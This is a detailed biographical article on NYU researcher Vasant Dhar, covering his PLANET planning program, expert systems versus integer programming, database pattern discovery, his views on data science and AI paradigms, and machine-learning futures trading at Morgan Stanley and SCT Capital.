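# Vasant Dhar: a career in artificial intelligence, finance and data science

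## Education and the doctorate: from chemical engineering to the PLANET planning program

Vasant Dhar is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher at New York University (NYU), where he is a professor of business at the Stern School of Business and a professor of data science. He earned his first degree, in chemical engineering, in India in 1978 and moved to Pittsburgh for graduate study. He joined the NYU faculty in September 1983, some months before completing his doctorate. In the 1990s he brought machine learning to trading groups at Morgan Stanley, and he later founded SCT Capital, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. He edited the journal *Big Data* from 2013 to 2018 and has taught at NYU's Center for Data Science since 2015. By the end of 2025 he had published a general book on AI, *Thinking With Machines*, and was working on a program that values companies the way his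 NYU colleague Aswath Damodaran does.

### Degrees

Vasant Dhar's NYU Stern faculty page lists a Bachelor of Technology in chemical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi (1978) and a Ph.D. from the University of Pittsburgh, with a specialization in artificial intelligence (1984). His curriculum vitae (Dhar, 2021) dates these degrees to May 1978 and June 1984 and adds a Master of Philosophy, also from Pittsburgh, in August 1982. His profile on the ranking site AcademicInfluence.com wrongly credits him with a doctorate and a master's in computer science from Columbia University and a bachelor's in electrical engineering. His faculty page and CV contradict all three.

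The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Vasant K. Dhar*, an entry in a database of doctorates, lists Harry E. Pople as the advisor. The dissertation, *PLANET*, presents a program of the same name that helps managers draw up and examine formal planning models. None of these records identifies the school within the university that awarded the degree. Pople's career suggests that it was the business school but doesn't confirm it. According to *Obituary* (Hart, 2011), a notice in the university's newspaper, Pople retired as a professor of business administration, but his earlier appointments also covered computer science, and from 1976 he co-directed the university's Decision Systems Laboratory.

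### Artificial intelligence in Pittsburgh around 1980

Much of the AI of that time rested on an idea from Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics who taught at neighboring Carnegie Mellon University. Simon held that human rationality is bounded. People have too little attention to weigh every option and choose the best, as economists commonly modeled them doing. Instead, they rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that direct them to the promising part of a problem, and stop at the first acceptable choice. Dhar told The Motley Fool (2026), an investment publisher, that economists accepted this point but set it aside because it spoiled their mathematical models. AI researchers built on it. A program with good heuristics could search a space of possibilities far too large to examine in full.

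The main product of this approach was the expert system, a program that applies knowledge taken from human experts and written down explicitly, often as if-then rules. Dhar (1985) described the conditions that called for one in *On the Plausibility and Scope of Expert Systems in Management*, a paper Simon commented on in draft. Expert systems were meant for problems with ambiguous and fragmentary data, a very large number of possible answers, and no formal theory to decide between them. Experts in such fields relied on experience, which the builders of these systems spent years extracting. Dhar also noted that adding knowledge to a finished system often changed its behavior in ways that nobody had foreseen or wanted.

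Pople had helped to build one of the most ambitious of these programs. In the early 1970s he began working with Jack Myers, who chaired Pittsburgh's Department of Medicine, on a system first called DIALOG and later INTERNIST-1. It covered all of general internal medicine, according to the University of Pittsburgh Department of Biomedical Informatics' *History*, whereas MYCIN, a well-known contemporary, dealt only with bacterial infections and the antibiotics to treat them. INTERNIST-1 matched a patient's findings to diseases using weights for factors such as how strongly a finding should arouse suspicion of a disease and how much it mattered clinically, so that massive bleeding counted for more than low back pain. It then worked on one set of competing diagnoses at a time and postponed the rest, which helped with patients who had two diseases.

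Dhar watched INTERNIST question an expert and arrive at the right diagnosis, and he told The Motley Fool that he decided on the spot: "This is what I'd like to do with my life." He was recalling the moment some forty years later, but his choice of supervisor is consistent with his account.

An expert system relies on knowledge that people write down, whereas a machine-learning program finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions. In his podcast *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, the computer scientist says that researchers spent fifty years trying to write intelligent programs by hand before they found that training them was easier and worked better.

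### A planning problem and the rules that failed

Dhar's doctoral project applied the methods of medical AI to management. A consultation with a diagnostic program draws on one body of expertise and ends with an answer, but Dhar pointed out that a company's long-range plan draws on the knowledge of many people in different departments, none of whom is an expert on the whole, and that they keep revising it as conditions change.

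Dhar had seen this at first hand in the summer of 1982, when a group from Carnegie Mellon studied planning at a plant that made large computers. *Knowledge-Based Support Systems for Long Range Planning* (Kosy and Dhar, 1983) reported the results. Each year the plant had to give its parent group 448 numbers (64 lines for each of seven years) covering such things as spending, staff and floor space. These numbers were based on a much larger set of estimates that individual engineers and analysts kept in their own files. Staff regenerated the plan several times in a planning cycle, often discarded the old documents, and did not record why they had made changes. In one case, managers had decided to send a fraction of the plant's module assembly to factories overseas. The decision changed the spending figures, but the formal plan included neither the decision nor the judgment behind the chosen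 fraction.

PLANET addressed the same kind of problem. In *PLANET*, Dhar and Pople (1985) describe a large computer manufacturer, which they call CMC, whose planning managers were dissatisfied with their existing software and wanted an intelligent "planner's assistant". (The company in the 1983 study also has a pseudonym, and neither publication says whether the two are the same.) A new computer takes several years to go from planning to stable production, and in the meantime planners must make assumptions about matters such as which parts to buy, which to make, where to make them and how to test them. Software at the time could recalculate a plan when a number changed, but it kept no record of the assumptions behind the formulas.

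The first attempts were ordinary expert systems. Dhar and Pople asked experienced planners for their rules and programmed them in OPS5 and then AMORD, two languages for rule-based reasoning. When tested on real cases, the programs did not match what the experts did. Dhar and Pople (1987), in *Rule-Based Versus Structure-Based Models for Explaining and Generating Expert Behavior*, explain the failure with a single rule: if the throughput of material increases, then it is likely (0.8) that the plant needs additional labor. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, the rule writer's degree of belief in the conclusion when the condition is true.

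A plant expert who had to state such a rule would want to qualify it. The plant might need no extra labor if managers could change the work rules, lay out the floor more efficiently, or send part of the production elsewhere. The figure of 0.8 combines all these circumstances into one number, and nobody can recover them from it. A planner who knows for certain that half the work is about to move to another site has no way to include that knowledge in the rule.

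The AI researcher Jon Doyle had proposed dropping the number and writing out the exceptions: increase labor *unless* part of the process goes to another facility, *unless* the work rules change, and so on. Dhar and Pople found that this produced too many rules, which were hard to keep up to date because the facts of the business kept changing. They also noticed that different experts, or the same expert on different days, gave different rules for what looked like the same situation. They concluded that in many cases the experts had been assuming different things about the plant, rather than being inconsistent. On this view, a planner reasons from a more detailed mental model of the factory, and a rule only summarizes how that model behaves under one set of assumptions.

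### How PLANET builds a model

PLANET therefore stores, at four levels, the parts a planner could use to build such a picture. The examples below come from the 1987 paper, in which the plant has to check modules, the electronic boards that go into a computer.

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A broad job within the plant | Checking assembled modules |
| Configuration | An arrangement of steps that does the job | Integrated or distributed diagnostics |
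| Activity | One step in the arrangement | The functional test, which finds parts that perform outside their limits |
| Method | A way to carry out the step, with its costs | The FC-333 tester ($25,000 and 600 square feet) or the QV tester ($50,000 and 400 square feet) |

A module first goes through a test for assembly faults, typically short and open circuits, then a functional test, and finally a test at working speed. Material flows connect these activities to one another and to the repair area. Each method has formulas relating its inputs to its outputs, and amounts or formulas for the labor, capital and floor space it needs.

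The program builds a complete model from the top down, alternating between two modes. In the constrained mode, it follows fixed relationships among choices. For example, the functional test and the speed test cannot use the FC-333 method at the same time, so picking it for the functional test removes it from the options for the speed test. When these relationships don't narrow the choices any further, the program switches to a heuristic mode, in which it compares the remaining options by the resources they need and picks one, unless the user wants to decide.

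PLANET stores a reason for every choice. If a constraint forced the choice, the reason is the list of earlier choices that led to it, and if the choice was heuristic, the reason is the preference that decided it. When a planner later withdraws a decision, the program can follow these links to undo whatever depended on that decision alone and leave the rest of the plan in place.

The stored reasons also help when the program reaches a step with no workable option. In *An Approach to Dependency Directed Backtracking Using Domain Specific Knowledge*, Dhar and Quayle (1985) describe a plan that put saving floor space ahead of saving money. For the speed test, this priority favored a machine that needed $6 million of capital and 2,000 square feet over one that needed $2 million and 4,000 square feet. After a few such choices, the program reached a step where every remaining option exceeded the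 capital available. Because it had recorded the advantages and disadvantages of each earlier selection, it could look for the one whose reversal would save the most capital, without having to retrace its steps in order. Dhar and Quayle called this second guessing, and it worked better than the first guess because the program had by then identified which resource was short.

### Doubling the volume and moving the tests

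Dhar and Pople best show the difference between PLANET and a set of rules with a worked example. In it, 110 modules arrive at the functional test from the test for assembly faults. Of these, 100 pass and go on to the speed test, and 10 fail and go to repair.

Suppose first that the plant has to handle twice the volume. If the proportions hold, 220 modules arrive, 200 pass and 20 go to repair. PLANET applies the larger flows to every connected activity, ten of them in the small fragment Dhar and Pople draw, and recalculates the resources each one needs. The activities and their connections do not change. An ordinary financial modeling package with the right formulas could do the same, and the old rule about throughput and labor might also give sound advice if its unstated assumptions happened to be true.

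Now suppose management decides to move module production and testing to another plant. Changing the 110, the 100 or the 10 cannot express this decision, because the activity those numbers describe no longer exists. The user tells PLANET to drop the module-check function. The program deletes the function along with the configuration, activities and methods inside it, withdraws the choices that depended on them, and helps the user connect the remaining parts in a new way. It then recalculates, and the additional labor for checking modules comes to zero. The old rule would still put the need for more labor at 0.8 until an expert amended it or wrote new rules for the altered factory.

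The 1985 paper includes a longer example, an annotated session with the program. The existing plan was based on the assumption that the repair area would trace each fault to within three chips. Because that work is slow, the module-testing area had been given a faster, coarser method. When the user withdraws the assumption, PLANET reports that four areas of the plan are affected and starts to rebuild them. It selects a slower, more thorough arrangement for testing, then rules out slow arrangements for repair because at least one of the two areas must usually handle high volume.

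At each point the user can ask why. For one choice, the program lists less unfinished work on the floor and higher throughput as advantages, and higher capital cost as a disadvantage. For another, based on an instruction from the user, the explanation reads "YOU told me so." Dhar and Pople included this feature because PLANET's knowledge came from many people in the company, so managers would often be dealing with parts of the plan outside their expertise and would need to be informed as well as reassured.

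### The state of the project in 1985

The session demonstrates the program on a simplified section of the factory and provides most of the available evidence. The program ran on a VAX-11/780, a common research computer of the period. At the end of the 1985 paper, Dhar and Pople acknowledge that it incorporated only limited knowledge of CMC's manufacturing, which they had assembled by hand from company documents and staff. Even in the published session, the program has to prompt the user for the activity that accepts defective modules. A full version would probably take another one or two man-years, mostly from CMC's staff. Dhar and Pople expected that work to be largely mechanical because the reasoning machinery was in place. They had not extensively tested the part of the program that would let it take in new alternatives and form new rules, which a planning tool for a changing business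 would need.

Neither the 1985 nor the 1987 paper reports that CMC used PLANET to make a real plan, or compares its plans with those of human planners. By contrast, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) systematically evaluated INTERNIST-1 on 19 published hospital cases in *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. Dhar and Pople did test their early rule-based planners against experts, and those trials are fairly good evidence that the rules were inadequate. For the replacement, they offer worked examples and their own judgment, in 1987, that it was useful for explaining and reproducing expert behavior. They add that they would need further evidence before extending the approach to other kinds of planning. The papers show that the design was coherent and that a working program could carry it out on a small scale, but it is unknown whether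 it would have saved a planning manager any time or money.

Dhar also saw a limit that more programming would not have removed. In his 1985 paper on management, he called PLANET a "reactive support tool". It could work out the consequences of a change of plan, but a person had to supply the change and think of the alternatives from which PLANET chose. He expected computers to remain unable to do this creative part of a manager's job in the near future.

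## At New York University: from expert systems to data science

Dhar finished PLANET while on the NYU faculty and kept working on programs that held knowledge taken from people for the rest of the 1980s. By 1993 he was writing about programs that search databases for patterns, and twenty years later he argued that knowledge drawn from data should be tested by its predictions.

### Posts and teaching

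When Dhar arrived in September 1983, the Stern School was still called the Graduate School of Business Administration, the name that appears on the 1987 paper by Dhar and Pople. He worked in information systems and later chaired that area, according to MIT's undated *Biographical Sketch*. An older NYU Stern profile lists him as co-director of its Center for Business Analytics from 2006 and as Daniel P. Paduano Fellow from 2009 to 2011. By the spring of 2014, the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2014) was calling him the center's director.

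Dhar's CV lists him as a professor at NYU's Center for Data Science and director of graduate studies for its Ph.D. program, both from September 2015. The date fits the professorship better, since the program opened in fall 2017, according to Hotcourses Abroad's course listing, *PhD in Data Science*. Kempe (2021), then the center's director, reported in its newsletter that the program's first two students had graduated by spring 2021. A speaker biography from Alpha Events for a March 2025 conference still described Dhar as co-director of the program. He has probably given up the post since then, because the NYU Center for Data Science's *Joint Faculty* page names Cristina Savin as director of graduate studies for the Ph.D. and does not include Dhar, although his Stern page still gives his title as Professor of Data Science.

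That NYU Stern page also lists him as the Robert A. Miller Professor of Business. His January 2021 CV does not list the chair, so the school probably awarded it later, but the year is unclear.

His courses combine data science with finance. His CV lists Systematic Investing (investing by fixed program), Data Science and Machine Learning, and FinTech, and the Stern page adds Prediction and Tech Innovation.

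### An expert system against an optimizer

Dhar and Ranganathan (1989), in *Experiments with an Integer Programming Formulation of an Expert System*, tested whether integer programming, a standard mathematical method, could match a program that reasoned from an expert's rules. Their test problem was assigning teachers to courses, a small version of the planning problem that PLANET addressed. Teachers have preferences, each course needs a certain number of sections, and a teacher may go on leave after the schedule is complete. Dhar and Ranganathan published the work in 1990 as *Integer programming vs. expert systems*.

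MCC, an industry research consortium, developed the expert system after its researchers had spent about a year analyzing the problem with an experienced department head at the University of Texas. The system makes one assignment at a time, choosing the one its rules rank highest at that point, and stores a reason for each, much as PLANET did. In one example, a teacher named Sartre wants a philosophy course that already has its maximum number of sections. The program traces the conflict to Sartre's request, withdraws the request and tries one of the alternatives he has listed.

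Integer programming handles the whole schedule as a single calculation. Dhar and Ranganathan defined a variable xᵢⱼₜ that equals 1 if teacher i gives course j in term t, and 0 otherwise. They attached a cost cᵢⱼₜ to each possible assignment and had the solver look for the schedule that

minimizes z = Σ cᵢⱼₜ xᵢⱼₜ

subject to constraints, for example that only professors teach graduate courses and that everyone carries a minimum load. There were about 700 variables and 300 constraints. The costs expressed the preferences. For the least flexible teachers, a course they wanted cost 1 and an alternative they had listed cost 10, while for the most flexible the figures were 5 and 6. If one teacher of each kind wants the same course, giving it to the inflexible one costs 1 + 6 = 7 and giving it to the other costs 5 + 10 = 15, so the inflexible teacher gets it.

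The solver either found a schedule in under five minutes or never found one, even after many hours. Changing the required teaching load by as little as 2% could change the running time by orders of magnitude. The expert system usually took one to two hours. It also often failed to complete a schedule, but its partial schedules showed which courses still had no teacher, so the department head could hire visitors to teach them. Dhar and Ranganathan used these partial schedules to work out which of the solver's constraints to loosen.

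When the solver succeeded, about three-quarters of its assignments matched the expert's. A few of the others pleased the expert, but more of them were undesirable. Suppose Helga already has the minimum load of 9 and Hegel has 12, and only these two can teach an extra section of Ethics. The solver picks Hegel, because he is more flexible and so has a lower cost in the model, though a sensible chairman would pick Helga. In the expert system, a condition that favors the least loaded teacher prevents this. With the solver, somebody has to build the preference into the costs or limit Hegel's load, and a badly chosen limit can rule out good schedules. Dhar and Ranganathan often could not tell why the solver had made an assignment, even after studying the data at length.

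The trial was uneven because they derived many of the solver's constraints from the expert system's rules, and they gave no figure for how often the expert system itself agreed with the expert. The evidence on running times and failures is stronger, although it comes from one department's data. They concluded that a program of either kind should support the person making the schedule rather than try to replace them, because no system could anticipate every consideration, such as a chairman's feeling that someone was teaching too much of one topic.

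### Patterns in business databases

The scheduling rules had taken a year of work with an expert. In *Abstract-Driven Pattern Discovery in Databases* (1993), Dhar and Tuzhilin started instead from data that companies already had in large amounts. They were working with a firm that collected and analyzed data on consumer purchases. Its analysts searched the records by hand for clients with unusual requests. Dhar and Tuzhilin wanted the computer to do this open-ended searching on its own and to describe the patterns it found in terms that a manager would use.

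A person still has to supply the terms. In the running example, a credit card company defines a "yuppie" as someone who either has a Gold card or is under 35 and earns more than $80,000 a year. It places yuppies beside students and senior citizens in a hierarchy of customer types, and adds functions that turn an address into a city or borough and a date into a year. The user then chooses a few of these terms and a way of combining the records, such as counting or summing.

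The program uses these choices to build a small summary table, which Dhar and Tuzhilin call an abstract. It reads each customer's record once, checks which categories apply and updates the matching row. For example, the record for Jack, who is 33, earns $65,000, holds a Gold card and lives on Third Avenue, adds one to the count of yuppies in Manhattan. If the finished table shows 95,000 New York yuppies in Manhattan, 3,500 in Brooklyn, 1,000 in Queens and 500 in the Bronx, the program divides 95,000 by the total of 100,000 and reports that New York yuppies live in Manhattan, with a strength of 95%. The strength of a rule "if p, then q" is the share of cases satisfying p that also satisfy q.

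A rule can be strong but useless. For example, every yuppie in Manhattan lives in New York, so that rule has a strength of 100%, but a manager learns nothing from it. The program therefore uses the hierarchy to guide its search. A user who asks about yuppies in expensive restaurants also gets comparisons with students, senior citizens and cheaper restaurants. The user may then learn that yuppies outspend the other groups at cheaper restaurants too, which a test of the original question would have missed.

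The paper uses illustrative numbers, so it shows how the method works but not whether the firm's analysts benefited from it. A rule's strength also describes only the records already in the database. Dhar and Tuzhilin tested whether differences were statistically significant, but a pattern could pass that test and still fail to hold the following year.

Dhar's work still included the older methods at this point. Dhar and Stein (1997), in *Intelligent Decision Support Methods*, presented symbolic AI, neural networks, evolutionary methods and learning from examples to business readers as a set of tools. The book included seven case studies of organizations that had used AI on specific problems. They published a second book that year, *Seven Methods for Transforming Corporate Data into Business Intelligence*. Kendall (1998), reviewing it for a programmers' association, found its account of neural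 networks clearer than some academic ones.

### Prediction as the test of knowledge

Dhar's best-known statement on data science is *Data Science and Prediction* (2013), which Wladawsky-Berger called one of the best papers on the subject. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Dhar (2012) discussed two problems that philosophers raise about induction. Conclusions drawn from observations are never certain, and many models can fit the same facts. He proposed that very large amounts of data greatly reduce these problems.

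The published article defines data science as "the study of the generalizable extraction of knowledge from data." In an ordinary database query, the user specifies a pattern and gets back the records that fit it. Dhar was interested in the reverse case, where the user has the records but does not know what to ask. He took his standard for a good answer from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper admired Einstein's theory of relativity because it made bold predictions that observation could have proved false, and distrusted psychoanalytic theories because they could be made to fit almost any behavior. By this standard, a pattern counts as knowledge if it holds for cases that were not used to find it.

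His example is a health care database of people with Type 2 diabetes, of whom 5% develop complications. Nobody knows in advance what question to ask of the data to identify them. An analyst first turns each patient's history into something a program can use, for instance by counting the medications the patient took before diagnosis as a rough measure of health. A learning program might then find that complications are many times more common among people over 36 who take six or more medications. A simpler rule would leave out age. The analyst tests both rules on patients and periods outside the original data, counts the false alarms and missed cases, and chooses the simpler rule if it does at least as well.

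A doctor can use a rule that passes to decide whom to watch, but the rule doesn't show that cutting the number of medications would help, because people on many drugs may be sicker to begin with. Dhar wrote that settling this requires knowing how the data came about and, ideally, having comparable patients who received different treatments by chance. He disagreed on this point with Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, who had claimed that large amounts of data made the traditional scientific method obsolete. Dhar thought that accurate patterns could point researchers toward a theory, particularly in medicine and the social sciences, where existing theories predict poorly.

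The article is less convincing on the benefits of large datasets. Dhar lists three sources of error in prediction (a model of the wrong form, too small a sample, and chance) and says that big data greatly reduces the first and eliminates the second. That is true only if the records represent the people the prediction is about. A million patient records would still mislead if doctors had given a new drug mainly to the sickest, as his own discussion of causes implies. He also suggests that where conditions keep changing, one might use the best available model and update it periodically. This is sensible but fits awkwardly with Popper, because a model is hard to refute if its builders keep refitting it, even if each version can fail its own test.

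Much of the article is about training data scientists. Dhar wanted them to learn statistics, computing, and the difference between correlation and cause. He also wanted them to learn to recognize when two unlike problems have the same structure, a skill he considered closer to a craft. He complained that universities taught these things in separate departments and had yet to teach people to combine them. Two years later he joined the Center for Data Science.

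### Editing *Big Data*

Dhar was by then editor in chief of *Big Data*, an academic journal on the analysis and use of very large data sets. His CV lists the job from March 2013 to March 2018, but the older Stern profile lists it under 2014. The journal editorials on his CV begin in June 2014 with "The Rise of Machines in Financial Markets". He wrote about finance again that December, on whether machines can analyze stock market sentiment, and in June 2015, in "Should You Trust Your Money to a Robot?" He also covered predictive analytics in health care in September 2014 and the scope of deep learning a year later.

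The subjects became broader after that. In 2016 he wrote about the future of AI and, with the Indian technology entrepreneur Nandan Nilekani and two others, about data in primary education. An editorial on AI in sports followed in September 2017. That December he asked "Should We Regulate Digital Platforms?" He pursued the question outside the journal over the next year, in articles on social media and control of personal data for CNBC, *The Washington Post* and *The Hill*.

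### Four stages of artificial intelligence

In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2023) placed these changes of method within a history of the whole field. He borrowed the framework from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. Kuhn held that scientists work within a paradigm, an accepted set of theories and methods, until the problems it cannot handle pile up and another paradigm replaces it. Dhar divided the field's history into the following stages.

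| Stage | Source of knowledge | Bottleneck it removed | Problem it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems (late 1960s to late 1980s) | Human experts | Earlier programs searched well but had little knowledge of the world | Experts and engineers needed years to write the rules down |
| Machine learning (from the late 1980s) | Databases of prepared examples | People no longer had to write the rules | People still had to choose and label the features in the data |
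| Deep learning | Raw images, text and sound | Networks with many layers learned the features themselves | Each system did one task, and nobody could easily read what it had learned |
| General intelligence | Text and other data on almost any subject | Knowledge carried over to new tasks, and people could use ordinary language | Answers may be false, and the system's goals may differ from its users' |

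Medical diagnosis shows how the stages differ. For an expert system, a doctor had to state the link between a disease and its symptoms. A machine-learning program could find the link in the records of people with and without pneumonia, but someone had to describe a scan to it in terms such as "inflammation". A deep network could process the scan directly, but a model trained on one hospital's cases might not work at another. Dhar expects systems of the fourth stage to combine what they learn about pneumonia with knowledge of other diseases and places. He calls this ability to transfer knowledge "general intelligence" and attributes it to models such as the one behind ChatGPT, though in 2023 he did not consider it complete.

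His own papers follow the first two stages closely. The failed rules that preceded PLANET and the year spent on the scheduling system illustrate the first bottleneck, and the paper with Tuzhilin belongs to the turn toward data. The 2013 diabetes example still depends on an analyst to think of counting medications, work that deep learning later reduced. In 2019, Dhar and two co-authors published a paper that applied image-recognition networks to financial data.

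Dhar's career did not follow this sequence neatly, however. When rules proved inadequate in Pittsburgh, he turned to a more detailed model that people still had to build by hand, and learning from data came later. The 1993 program found its own patterns but searched using a vocabulary that people had written, so it belonged to both of the first two stages. His CV lists papers on reasoning with explicit knowledge as late as 1995, and the 1997 book with Stein treats the competing approaches as tools to choose among. Integer programming, the rival method in his 1990 experiment, falls outside the four stages.

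The stages in the field's history overlap in the same way. Dhar cites a 1958 neural network and a 1959 checkers program that learned from experience, both older than the expert systems that come first in his table. His stages describe which approach dominated more accurately than when each one began.

Dhar concedes that a new paradigm can be worse than the old one in some respects, and his main example is explanation. PLANET and the scheduling system could give the reason for a choice because they had stored it. A large neural network spreads what it has learned across billions of weights. Dhar wrote in 2023 that it was not obvious whether the current approach could be made to produce explanations or would have to be combined with the symbolic methods he had started with.

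## Machine-learning trading: Morgan Stanley and SCT Capital

While Dhar's research was turning from rules to data, he saw machine learning succeed at ACNielsen, a market research company that tracks what consumers buy. In *My Interview with AI Expert, Author, and Professor Vasant Dhar*, a 2026 MarketWatch interview by Sincere, he said the methods were good at finding and predicting buying patterns. (The firm he worked with for his 1993 paper with Tuzhilin was in the same business and may have been ACNielsen.) In 1994 he took these tools to a proprietary trading group at Morgan Stanley that traded with the bank's own money.

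### Wall Street in the 1990s

Wikipedia's article on Dhar dates his time at Morgan Stanley to 1994–1997 and credits him with creating its Data Mining Group, which worked on predicting markets and customer behavior. He most likely kept his post at NYU during this period and either took leave or divided his time. MarketWatch's introduction to the interview says that he left academia in 1994, but his CV lists one continuous appointment at the Stern School from September 1983, and he published academic papers in 1994, 1995 and 1997. The biographical sketch from MIT mentions several years as a research scientist in a trading group but no resignation from NYU. None of these three accounts describes his arrangement with the university.

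Dhar told Sincere that Wall Street was then full of physicists, who liked physical models, and economists, who liked linear ones. Machine learning suited neither group, and both distrusted it. A physical model starts from an assumption about how prices move. A linear model gives each factor a fixed weight, so a rise in earnings adds the same amount to the forecast whatever else is happening. A learning program makes neither assumption and may find a pattern that holds only under certain conditions and that nobody can explain. The distrust also had a good statistical basis, because a program that tries enough patterns will always find some that fit the past by chance.

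Dhar said his tools substantially improved the group's performance, but he gave no figures. He continued building models at Deutsche Bank and told Sincere that he spun out SCT Capital as an independent firm in 1998. *SCT Capital Management*, a profile by the investment data provider Preqin, also gives that year.

The firm's own description, reprinted in Best Practice AI's *SCT Capital Management $350 Adaptive Quant Trading hedge fund is fully automated*, lists twelve years of proprietary trading at the two banks, followed by five years as an independent sub-adviser managing money for Deutsche Bank. If the twelve years began in 1994, they ended in about 2006, eight years after SCT was founded. Both accounts could be right if Dhar continued to trade Deutsche Bank's money through the new firm, but neither describes such an arrangement.

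### Searching for combinations

Dhar, Chou and Provost (2000), in *Discovering Interesting Patterns for Investment Decision Making with GLOWER*, explained why they thought markets needed a different kind of search. An indicator's correlation with what it is meant to predict rarely exceeds 0.1, and it may hold only for extreme values or in combination with other factors. For example, disappointing earnings might not affect stock returns in general but might affect them dramatically once the leading technology companies are excluded. They assumed that markets are unpredictable most of the time, so a program should be "generally agnostic but occasionally making bets."

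The usual tool was a decision tree, which divides the data by one variable at a time, choosing the division that helps most at each step. Dhar and his co-authors used 20 invented records of roller-blade buyers to show how this can go wrong. Gender is the only variable that helps by itself, so the tree starts there and produces the rule that men under 35 are heavy buyers, which is right 62.5% of the time. A rule combining state and age is more accurate, but the tree misses it because dividing by state brings no immediate improvement and the first division cannot be changed later.

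GLOWER is a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate rules and scores each against the data. It then makes new rules by swapping conditions between the best ones and changing a few at random. A condition that looks useless alone can therefore survive as part of a good combination. GLOWER also uses the splits a decision tree would favor, so it doesn't have to start from purely random rules.

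In a test on weekly returns of stocks in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the best version of GLOWER was right 73% of the time when it made a prediction, but it made one in only 3.4% of cases. The 73% figure overstates how accurate it would be in trading, because the researchers had left out weeks with small price moves, which a trader cannot identify in advance. In a second test, GLOWER predicted 20 days ahead whether a company's earnings would differ sharply from analysts' forecasts. Its rules covered two to six times as many cases as a decision tree's, with similar or better accuracy. However, the researchers counted a prediction as an error only if it confused a good surprise with a bad one, although about three-quarters of the reports held no surprise. Both tests measured correct predictions rather than profit.

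### From prices to positions

*Prediction in Financial Markets* (Dhar, 2011) describes most of the steps from market data to trades. Dhar used daily prices of futures on twelve stock indexes, including the S&P 500, the Nikkei 225 and the DAX. A futures contract lets a trader bet on a rise or a fall without owning the shares. He calculated 68 indicators from these prices for each market and day, such as the return over the past five days, recent volatility, and where the price stood within its recent range.

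The program had to predict the next day's return, adjusted for risk:

score = next day's return ÷ standard deviation of daily returns over about the past year

If a market's standard deviation is 1%, a rise of 0.5% scores 0.5. A market twice as volatile must rise by 1% to get the same score. This common scale let Dhar pool the twelve markets.

The program then looked for rules. In one illustration, 1,000 past cases have an average score of zero, but in 30 of them the two-day and five-day returns are both unusually high, and those 30 average 1. The rule is to buy whenever both conditions recur. Dhar allowed each rule only two indicators and three conditions. The 68 indicators form 2,278 pairs, and each pair can produce up to eight rules, so the program could generate at most 18,224 rules. It ranked them by average score, used the top 100 as signals to buy and the bottom 100 as signals to sell,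 and did nothing when no rule applied. Each trade lasted one period.

The size of a position also depends on volatility. To aim for the same dollar return per trade, a trader puts more money into a calm market than into a volatile one. If a typical daily move of $10,000 is acceptable, the position can be $1 million in a market with 1% daily volatility but only $500,000 in one with 2%. A fund also has to limit its total exposure. SCT says the AQT program trades more than 40 futures, holds positions for five days or less, and restricts both borrowing and the capital given to any one strategy.

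In the first of two tests, Dhar randomly divided the data up to June 2003 into halves 50 times, each time learning rules on one half and applying them to the other. When he set no limit on complexity, the rules' performance on the two halves was uncorrelated, as skeptics of the method would expect. Simple rules did better, and those covering the fewest cases did best, although earlier researchers had found such narrow rules (the "small disjuncts" of the paper's subtitle) especially prone to error. The rules still lost most of their apparent value on the second half. The top 100 buying rules that each covered at least 1% of cases kept about 32% of it, a share Dhar called the yield.

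The two halves of the data in the first test were not fully independent, because stock markets tend to move together and a random division can put the S&P 500's record for a given day in one half and the Dow Jones's record for the same day in the other. The second test, on data from July 2003 to May 2008, avoids that problem. The rules still had some predictive power on average, but results varied widely. For rules covering at least 1% of cases, the average score (buying minus selling) was 0.65 for the S&P 500 and −0.15 for the DAX. The selling rules as a group had a negative yield, which Dhar attributed to the tendency of stock markets to rise. He recommended rebuilding the set of rules periodically. The study did not deduct trading costs or allow for correlation among the 200 rules, so it is evidence of a pattern but does not show that a fund using the rules would be profitable.

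### Models that change their minds

Periodic rebuilding creates another problem, because slightly different data may produce a model that makes very different trades. Dhar and Yu (2020), in *On the Stability of Machine Learning Models*, called this the most vexing problem they had met in two decades of running a machine-learning fund. They measured it by the flip rate, the average share of decisions on which two models disagree when they are trained on different random samples of the same data. In one of their examples, three models are each right in seven cases out of ten, but any two disagree on six because each model gets different cases wrong.

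Dhar and Yu took records of forest types and replaced some of the labels with random ones. This let them control how predictable the problem was and how rare the outcome of interest was. When the two outcomes were equally common, as with a market's rises and falls, models beat chance even if a learnable pattern determined only 1% to 5% of the labels, but the models' decisions were unstable. Rare outcomes, such as loan defaults, were harder to predict. If the outcome occurred in 1% of cases, a pattern had to determine about half the labels before the model could beat chance.

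The experiment did not use market data, so it cannot show how stable SCT's own models were. Dhar and Yu only summarized their experience with those models: "simple models were stable but they did not work," while complex ones worked some of the time and were unstable.

### The arithmetic of small edges

Dhar does not think a trading program has to be right very often. He told The Motley Fool about a speech in which the tennis player Roger Federer said he had won about 80% of his 1,526 matches but only 54% of the points. A slight advantage on each point adds up over a match, and Dhar argued that a 54% success rate would be excellent in trading, provided that wins and losses are of equal size.

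Suppose a program has a 54% chance of winning each trade, and the trades are independent. The chance of more wins than losses in 100 trades is

P = Σ C(100, k) × 0.54ᵏ × 0.46¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 100,

which comes to about 76%. In 1,000 trades it is over 99%. This is why the approach suits short-term trading, which also supplies many more past cases to learn from than long-term investing does.

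However, small changes in the assumptions can eliminate the profit. If each trade wins or loses one dollar, the average gain is 0.54 − 0.46, or 8 cents. Trading costs of 8 cents would use up all of it, and costs of 5 cents would reduce the chance of a profit over 1,000 trades to about 82%. The size of losses matters as much. If a losing trade costs $1.20, the program loses about a cent per trade on average, even though it wins more often than it loses. Dhar therefore warned in the 2011 paper that a system can lose money while winning 90% of the time, or make money while winning a third of the time. As an example of success with a modest win rate, he cited the tennis player Boris Becker, who won almost 80% of his matches with little more than 52% of the points because he tended to win the important ones.

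Independence is also hard to achieve. If 1,000 trades come in groups of ten that always win or lose together, the program has in effect made only 100 bets, and its chance of coming out ahead falls back to 76%. Stock index futures are likely to behave this way during a crash.

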